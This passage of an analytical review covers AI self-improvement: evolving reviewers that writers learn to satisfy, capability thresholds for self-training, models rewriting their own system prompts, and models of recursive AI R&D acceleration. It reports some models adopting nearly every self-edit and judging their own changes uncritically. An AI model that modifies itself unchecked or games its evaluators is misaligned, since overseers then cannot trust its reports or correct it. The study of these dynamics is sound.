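The largest gain is in paper writing, where no automatic test exists. One of the four judges evolved during the RQGM run, but without it the acceptance rates are still 42% and 26%. The baseline may have been weak, because its frozen reviewer was apparently a prompt that accepted only 1% of the baseline writer's papers in the final test. Rejecting nearly everything gives the writer almost no guidance, so a better fixed reviewer might have narrowed the gap. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, a fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 papers in the validation set. When the reviewer was replaced during the run, acceptance ended at about 90%, which left some differences between papers to select on.

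Rewarding RQGM's reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers made them stricter. HGM-H's evolved reviewer accepted 45% of human papers but between 64% and 86% of machine-written ones. RQGM's reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of the papers RQGM itself generated. It was also less accurate on human papers, at 80% compared with 88% for HGM-H's. Iacob and colleagues describe the change as correcting a bias towards AI-written work. But equal acceptance rates are right only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and no human experts judged the machine-written ones.

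In proof writing, RQGM pulled ahead only after a longer search. One of the three graders had evolved alongside its prover. The other two graders gave that prover 4.03, compared with 3.60 for HGM-H and 4.08 for a hand-designed prover. None of these differences is reliable, because the test had only 20 problems and the standard errors were about 0.4.

### The anchor as a new ceiling

Iacob calls a fixed test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news article about the project. RQGM raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the anchor is also a fixed test. If the loop measures accuracy on the whole anchor exactly, each new reviewer must get at least one more item right than the last. An anchor of 100 items therefore allows at most 100 replacements, after which the reviewer stays fixed and the writers can again learn to satisfy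 it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is poor, and that a good anchor still confines them to its own standard.

The collected machine-written papers allow further changes only on the assumption that each one deserved rejection. The loop would need new human judgements to identify which ones did.

Hillis's sorting networks and the Core War warriors don't face this limit, because the rules decide every contest exactly. Evolving the test cases can't make a wrongly sorted sequence count as correct. The tests can still be unrepresentative, but a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones can sort any 16 numbers, so checking all of those sequences shows whether the final design works.

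## Whether self-improvement needs a minimum model capability

Even good tasks and an exact evaluator are of little use to an agent that can't produce better versions of itself. Von Neumann addressed this problem in his work on self-copying machines. The machines people build can usually make only things simpler than themselves, yet living things can have more complex descendants. He concluded that an automaton must be above a critical level of complexity to build others at least as complex as itself. By complexity he meant roughly the difficulty of what a machine can do, though he never defined it exactly.

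His design for a machine above this level has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and a controller that runs the other two in order. The machine carries a tape that describes all three parts. The copier copies this tape twice, the constructor uses one copy to build a second machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The second machine can then repeat the process.

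Suppose the tape also describes an extra part, such as an arm. A random change to that description gives all later machines a different arm, possibly a better one. But a change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller can leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Langton (1984) and Byl (1989) described far simpler loops that can copy themselves but cannot build whatever a tape describes.

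### Introspection as the threshold

In their 2026 paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models. They define introspection as a model's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct flaws in it. They conjecture that below some level of this ability, errors accumulate or progress stalls, and that at or above it, each round of self-improvement can bring a real gain.

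The formal part of the argument starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any procedure $f$ that turns one program into another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes. For example, let $f$ turn any text $x$ into a program that prints $x$. The theorem then gives a program that prints its own source code. An English instruction can do the same: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it ends up with the instruction itself.

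If $f$ instead turns $x$ into a program that simulates $x$ for a limited time, the theorem gives a program that simulates itself. To get self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues let $f$ simulate a program, score the run and return a modified version. Taken literally, this makes $f(e)$ the modified version of $e$, so the theorem finds a program whose behaviour the modification leaves unchanged, rather than one that improves itself. Letting $f(x)$ be a program that outputs the modified version of $x$ fixes this. The theorem then gives a program that outputs a modified version of itself, which is the kind of program their appendix analyses.

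They prove that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites, and that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to any part of itself must contain a description of itself and a way to read it.

These theorems don't show that the program gets better. In one of the supporting lemmas, the program steps through every possible content of its changeable parts and accepts every change, so it finds good programs only by exhaustive search. The necessity result also has limited relevance to coding agents, which can read their source code from a file system and don't need to carry a description of it. Self-description by itself requires very little capability, since a few lines of Python can print their own source. The paper lists as an open problem whether the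 proposed threshold would be sudden or gradual.

Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have crossed the threshold, but they call this an "architectural assessment" that doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They point out that no one has established that deployed models can read or control their own weights, and that one pass through a standard model allows only a limited depth of computation. A model's statements about itself may also just repeat phrases from its training data.

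Some of these limits have partial answers. The paper acknowledges that a self-description needn't list every weight, and that step-by-step reasoning partly gets around the limit on depth. Experiments on self-knowledge have produced conflicting results. Binder and others (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first, but Song and others (2025) compared 21 models and found no such advantage.

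A model also doesn't need a readable self-model to improve, since ordinary training changes its weights without any description of what each weight does. Experiments with models of different strengths test a more practical requirement, the ability to tell their own good answers and edits from bad ones.

### Closed-loop training at three model sizes

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles to test whether self-improvement needs a minimum model capability. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knaves". B must be a knave, because a knight who said this would be lying. A's statement is therefore true, so A is a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

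The training loop was closed, meaning the model received only puzzles without answers and produced everything else itself. For each puzzle, it wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The loop discarded the rest. Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. In another version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and training favoured an accepted revision over the rejected draft before it.

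Qi and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For comparison, they repeated the training with labels taken from the true answers. The table shows accuracy after one round of training. For the self-judged version, it shows the result from the best of four cut-offs.

| Model | Before | Self-judged | Self-revised | Perfect labels |
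|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12B model came within a point of the result with perfect labels. The 4B model reached 44.1% after three self-judged rounds, and 44.8% after two when the second used harder puzzles. Two rounds with perfect labels brought it to 53.3%, which is 8.5 points higher than two self-judged rounds. After one round, the gap was about 6 points.

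The 1B model's 0.6-point gain is doubtful because the other three cut-offs lowered its accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. Poor judging explains only part of this failure, since even perfect labels raised the model's accuracy to just 12.5%.

Qi and colleagues also had the models judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 1B model accepted 32% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, while the 4B model accepted 52% and 42%. By the odds rule for imperfect evaluators, one round of selection at these rates multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 1.07 for the 1B model and 1.24 for the 4B model. But with so few solutions, the gap between each model's two acceptance rates has a standard error of about 10 points, so even the 4B model's 10-point gap could be due to chance.

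The 4B model was also better than the 1B model at revising solutions. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model made almost as many solutions wrong as it corrected.

The paper calls this a capability threshold and suggests that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30%. But the three Gemma models started at 8%, 31% and 48%, so the 30% figure only reflects where the middle one started. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 17.3% to 19.4% when trained on its own labels and to 30.6% with perfect ones. Self-judged training therefore achieved 16% of the gain from perfect labels, compared with 13% for Gemma 1B and 62% for Gemma 4B. These results fit either a threshold between 17% and 31% or a gain that rises steeply with starting accuracy. Model size is a poor guide to the gain, because Qwen is larger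 than Gemma 4B and gained much less.

Qi and colleagues cite contrary results from 2025, when R-Zero, EMPO and INTUITOR reported self-improvement in models with as few as 1.5 or 3 billion weights. INTUITOR rewards a model's confidence in its answers rather than having it judge them, so a model that judges badly might still benefit. Qi and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the subject or the model family. The wording of the prompt also matters, as Gemma 27B judged puzzle solutions with 68% accuracy under one prompt and 90% under another. If a minimum capability exists, it probably differs between tasks and training methods.

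Exceeding the supposed minimum didn't lead to open-ended improvement either. After three rounds, the 4B model solved 44.1% of puzzles on the first attempt, up from 31.0%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training had mostly made it more likely to solve puzzles it could already solve with enough attempts. When the researchers trained the same model on 20,000 broader problems, many without answers a program could check, its score rose by 1.6 points on 500 competition mathematics problems and fell by 0.2 points on school arithmetic.

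### Stronger models and their scaffolds

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), introduced by Zelikman and others in 2023, gave an early sign that scaffold editing also depends on the model's capability. STOP starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs this program on its own code. When the task was to learn a parity function from noisy examples, average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

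Xue and Yang, whom Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite, similarly found that self-designed improvement processes beat fixed ones only when the model was strong. The medium model did worse with the self-designed process than with the fixed one, but it may have improved under both. The reversal alone isn't evidence of a sudden change, because the ranking would also reverse if both processes gained smoothly from better models and the self-designed one gained faster.

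A bigger or more skilled model may not be better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues, who built the Mendel Gödel Machine, warn that a specialist model that is better at coding but weaker at general reasoning may improve itself less, because the editor has to work out from the logs why an agent failed. They describe this as a limitation of their system but give no result to support it.

Their transfer tests show how much a model's measured strength depends on its scaffold. With the same starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved far fewer SWE-bench tasks than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, although the paper describes V4-Pro as the stronger model. With a scaffold evolved on the Polyglot benchmark, V4-Pro scored 96.9% on that benchmark, compared with 93.3% for Qwen. A model that seems too weak to improve itself may therefore just have an unsuitable scaffold.

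### Fifty-four runs without an outside score

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) examined what models do when they must decide for themselves whether a change helps and when to stop. Six models could rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model was asked to create a better version of itself, in others a happier one, and in the rest it was given no goal. Each model did three runs per instruction, for a total of 54, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

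Stroganov later checked a sample of the changes adopted in the runs that asked for a better version. Each model answered one of its own test questions under the old and the new prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if the model made the same one with the answers in reverse order.

| Model | Runs it ended itself, out of 9 | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
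|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The Claude models rejected most of their drafts and always stopped on their own, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o adopted almost every draft, and one of its runs, which Stroganov extended, reached 101 versions without stopping. Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to its prompt and described the result as "a genuine step forward". None of the models accounted for the possibility that two test answers might differ by chance.

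These differences don't establish a capability threshold. Most of Opus's successes came from its first change, which replaced an empty prompt, and the few later changes by the two Claude models split evenly between better, worse and no clear difference. GPT-5.1 is more than a year newer than GPT-4o, yet it judged its own changes harmful more often than helpful. The verdicts on GPT-4o are hard to interpret. Stroganov concludes that its rewrites made no difference to its answers, but a judge that tends to pick whichever answer comes first would produce the same 20 ties. The study has no outside measure of success, so it can compare how models stop but can't show how much capability self-improvement needs.

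### Real thresholds and steep curves

Researchers have disagreed about a similar question since 2022, when Wei and others called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. Pass/fail marking accounts for some of these jumps in ability (see the first section), but others still appear under continuous scoring.

For a self-evolving agent, a jump caused by pass/fail scoring can still have real consequences, because an edit with one broken step may not work at all. Suppose a useful edit needs 20 correct steps, attempts are independent, and the evaluator recognises success. The agent's chance of finding the edit depends on its budget:

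| Reliability per step | One edit works | At least one of 30 works | At least one of 3,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 2% | 91% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 29% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When an agent is allowed 30 edits, self-improvement seems to start working somewhere between 70% and 90% reliability. An agent at 70% usually succeeds too if it is allowed 3,000, so the apparent minimum depends on the number of edits allowed.

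A real threshold can also arise from smooth changes in capability if the average effect of a round changes from harmful to helpful. Suppose 20% of variants are good, and one evaluator multiplies the odds of a good variant by 0.95 per round while another multiplies them by 1.05. After one round, the good shares are 19% and 21%, a difference that few experiments would detect. After 50 rounds, they are 2% and 74% if the multipliers stay the same. More rounds make the split sharper, but the dividing line between decline and improvement stays at a multiplier of exactly 1.

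To tell a threshold from a steep curve, researchers would need many models close together in capability, ideally saved copies from different stages of one training run, so that little else varies. They would run each model through the same self-improvement loop several times, with different budgets and numbers of rounds. If there is a threshold, the average gain per round would change sign at the same capability whatever the budget, and outcomes on either side would move further apart in longer runs. If the gain stays positive at every capability and only its size changes, the curve is steep but has no threshold. Scoring individual steps as well as finished tasks would show how much of the steepness comes from pass/fail marking.

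The evaluator also needs to be measured more precisely. Estimating the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions with a standard error of 3 percentage points would take about 550 solutions of each kind per model. Qi and colleagues used 50 of each.

To test the introspection conjecture, researchers could instead ask an agent to predict, before it tries an edit, which tasks the edit will fix and which it will break. If introspection matters, agents that make more accurate predictions should improve more over many rounds than other agents with similar coding ability.

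## When AI-assisted research becomes self-amplifying

An AI model that can't rewrite itself may still help people build a better one. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so improving one model can speed up work on the next. This larger loop includes human researchers, computer chips, training runs and everyone who checks the results. Better models make the research faster, but the remaining discoveries get harder to find.

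### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev's number $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, which appeared in the first section, compares these two effects. He derives it from an equation for the speed of progress,

$$\dot x(t) = r(t)\,f(x(t))\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))},$$

where capability $x$ is measured on his logarithmic scale of falling costs. The baseline $r$ stands for the staff, money and chips behind the research. The function $f$ shrinks as discoveries get harder, and the exponential is the speed-up from AI. This speed-up depends on capability at an earlier time, $t-\tau$, because researchers benefit from an improvement only once it has reached a model they can use.

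When capability rises by a small amount, harder problems lower the logarithm of the speed by $\sigma$ per unit of $x$. Better AI raises it by $\chi a$ per unit. Here $a$ is the recursive gain, meaning the boost to research if nothing held it back, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, review and deployment. If AI systems produce ten useful ideas a week but the company has enough chips to test only five, $\chi$ is about 0.5. Each gain speeds up further progress if $\chi a$ exceeds $\sigma$, or

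$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1.$$

The baseline $r$ doesn't appear in this ratio. Doubling the staff and chips doubles the speed both before and after a gain in capability, so the gain still changes the speed by the same proportion. A rich laboratory can therefore progress quickly at $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 0.5$ while a poor one progresses slowly at 1.2. A laboratory can still use money to raise $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ indirectly, for example by buying the chips to test the other five ideas.

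### Development delay

The delay $\tau$ doesn't move the threshold, but it limits how fast gains can grow. To show this, Burtsev compares two versions of history, one with a small lead $\xi$ in capability. If $v$ is the speed of progress, the lead changes according to

$$\dot\xi(t) = v\sigma\left[\mathcal{R}_{AI}\,\xi(t-\tau) - \xi(t)\right].$$

The earlier lead provides extra help with research, but the current lead makes problems harder. Speed multiplies both effects, so it affects how quickly the lead changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks. Even at enormous speed, the lead can grow at most $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$-fold per delay $\tau$, a rate of $\ln \mathcal{R}_{AI}/\tau$. With $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 1.2$ and the six-month delay that Burtsev assumes, it grows by at most 44% a year. Halving the delay would raise this limit to 107%.

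Delay also matters for models in which capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Economists often get this result from equations in which the rate of progress rises faster than capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) replaces these smooth equations with separate generations of AI. For example, if capability starts at 1 and each generation raises it by the square of its current value, the first five values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If a generation takes six months, capability reaches 1,806 after two years, whereas in the smooth equation with the same numbers it reaches infinity within six months.

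Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time. Infinitely many would fit into twelve months, for example, if the first took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before. He thinks generations are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily short, but growth can be faster than exponential even if they don't.

### A self-amplifying period that ends by itself

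$\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ can change as research advances. Burtsev supposes that the current approach to AI has a limit at $x = 1$ and that the hardening rate near it is $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$. With a transmitted fraction of 0.5 and a recursive gain of 6,

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{0.5 \times 6}{2/(1-x)} = 1.5\,(1-x).$$

The last column of the table gives the speed of progress relative to the start, $(1-x)^2e^{3x}$, assuming a fixed baseline and no delay.

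| Capability $x$ | Hardening $\sigma$ | $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.17 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

The self-amplifying period ends by itself at $x = 1/3$, when progress is only 21% faster than at the start. After that, AI remains useful, but each gain slows the next one down. At $x = 0.5$, research runs about 4.5 times as fast as it would without AI.

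Holding the transmitted fraction at 0.5 is a simplification. In Burtsev's own simulation with a gain of 6, the fraction rises towards 1 as AI improves, so $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ peaks at about 2.1 and stays above 1 until $x$ is about 0.67. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, at $x = 0.5$ and superintelligence at $x = 0.8$. The simulation reaches AGI after 8.4 years and superintelligence after 11.1 years, compared with 24 and 96 years without feedback. With a gain of 0.5, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the gains to illustrate different outcomes, so these dates aren't forecasts.

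A breakthrough that raises the limit could start another self-amplifying period. If the limit rose from 1 to 1.5 when capability was 0.5, the hardening rate would fall from 4 to 2 and $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ would rise from 0.75 to 1.5.

### Several laboratories together

Laboratories also learn from each other through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. For example, two laboratories, A and B, might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 units for every unit the other gains. A one-unit gain at A then leads to gains of 0.7 units at A and 0.4 at B in the next cycle, or 1.1 in total. In the cycle after that, A gains $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.65$ units and B gains $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.56$, or 1.21 in total. The total grows by 10% per cycle, although the gains would die out in either laboratory alone.

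For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these figures in a matrix $\mathbf{K}$, where $K_{ij}$ is the gain at laboratory $i$ from one unit at laboratory $j$. Without delays, the group is self-amplifying when the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. In his simulations, closed laboratories take 6.1 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, while an open group with 20% less research effort takes 2.8 years. These parameters are also illustrative, but the mathematics shows that measurements inside one company can miss a self-amplifying loop that runs through several companies.

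### The elasticity condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold in terms that researchers can try to measure. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency $A$, which doubles when better methods let a company train an equally capable model with half the computing power. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. If $\dot A$ is the rate of improvement in efficiency and $C$ is the capability of the models, the condition is

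$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ measures how past discoveries directly affect the search for new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so these industries need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. The product $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures the effect of AI on its own development. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. If the sum of the two terms exceeds 1, efficiency grows at an increasing rate even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

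The two thresholds are the same if we take $x$ in Burtsev's model to be the logarithm of $A$. Then $\sigma$ is $1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ and $\chi a$ is $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$. Burtsev's model adds the delay and the exchange between laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower than the research loop, but it can push a company over the threshold even if the research loop alone is too weak.

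### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Elasticities can fall as AI improves because better AI needs other inputs to be useful. The inputs that can become scarce are human judgement, chips for experiments, chips to run the AI researchers, training data, and computing power for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could cause temporary growth spurts.

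For example, a training process might have two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55 and overall efficiency rises by 82%. Another tenfold cut to the same step lowers the total only to 50.5, a gain of 9%. The acceleration then stops unless AI starts to improve the other step. Some steps also have natural limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

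A lasting acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks with clear scores, such as making an algorithm faster, and much more slowly at work that is harder to check. The research loop could then speed up without a similar effect on the wider economy.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To calibrate their condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks. They rewrite the condition as

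$$(\text{return to research}) \times \varepsilon_{E,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where $E$ is total research effort, including people and computing power.

The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year by one estimate, and so have staff and chips, so the return is set to 1. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is estimated at 6.5 because each 1% increase in training compute has raised the index by about 0.065 points, and a 1% efficiency gain from better algorithms is assumed to have the same effect. Raising the index by one point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort. If a one-point gain raises research effort by at least that much, it is enough to produce another one-point gain. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its Opus 4.7, so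 the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the actual increase per point. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between those two models, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Spreading this increase evenly over the 16 points gives $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% per point, which corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.56.

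The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the researchers say it is very likely too high. It also covers people's own tasks, whereas research effort includes experiments that AI may not speed up. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the effect per point started at zero and rose steadily, the effect of the latest point would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold for frontier training to tenfold for all methods combined. With everything else unchanged, the lower figure would put the threshold at 18% and the higher one at 7%. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore looks unlikely for the period as a whole, but the calculation doesn't rule it out now.

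### Returns to research under full automation

If AI did all the research, its effect on research effort would be easier to calculate. For this case, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

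In their model, efficiency grows according to

$$\dot A = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is now research labour alone. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder. A fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers when the software becomes twice as efficient, so $E$ is proportional to $A$. Progress then accelerates when $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. In Burtsev's terms, $r$ is the reproduction number of a fully automated laboratory without delays.

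An earlier analysis by Ho and Whitfill gave central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the period these estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates of $r$ leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

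Using the average values $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation leaves out bottlenecks and delay. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double every two weeks, but large training runs can take three months or more. In Burtsev's equation, the pace can grow by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ during each delay. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.39, a tenfold increase takes at least seven delays. That is 21 months if each delay lasts three months, or three and a half years if each lasts six. Laboratories could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

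The computing power needed for experiments could be a more serious obstacle. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Computing power would limit research less if small experiments are a good guide to what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed and conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to cross the threshold.

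### What laboratories report

The figures below, all self-reported by AI companies, measure how much AI contributes to their research. Chan and colleagues cite the first two, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the others.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic's research work done by AI under only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
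| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Baseline, 2024 | About 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat Anthropic's researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent running coding models | Baseline, early 2026 | 100 times as much, July 2026 |

These numbers show rapid adoption, but none is a reproduction number. A company might let AI write most of its code and still wait just as long for experiments. Even if AI did 80% of a project's work instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to a factor of five. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), people were still involved in all the work Anthropic rated.

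AI progress can also speed up because of a new method, without any change in how much AI helps with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible.

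Staff from METR, the nonprofit where Cunningham works, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

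The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR's finding that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

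Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* lists further reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

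Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

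A doubled pace doesn't require a reproduction number above 1. If staff and chips keep growing at a constant rate, and $\chi a$ and $\sigma$ stay constant, Burtsev's equation has a steady pace proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\mathcal{R}_{AI}} = 1 + \mathcal{R}_{AI} + \mathcal{R}_{AI}^2 + \dots$$

for $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ below 1. Each gain from outside the loop leads to a series of smaller gains, and together these double the pace when $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.5. If AI explains 80% of a doubling, the pace from AI alone is 1.8 times the old one and $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is about 0.44. It would be higher if AI had already been speeding up research before October 2025. This is close to the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, but both numbers are so rough that the agreement may be luck. A loop that had only recently passed 1 could also show a doubled pace on its way to a higher one.

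Staff reports suggest a much larger effect than the benchmarks do. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. They had earlier reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. If total research effort also doubled, it would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 index points above Mythos 5. But a reported twelvefold gain in productivity alongside a twofold gain in pace suggests that employees overestimate their gains, that much of their extra output doesn't reach the next model, or that its effects haven't appeared yet. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

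### Forecasts that depend on the feedback

Forecasters disagree about how soon the loop could become self-amplifying. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

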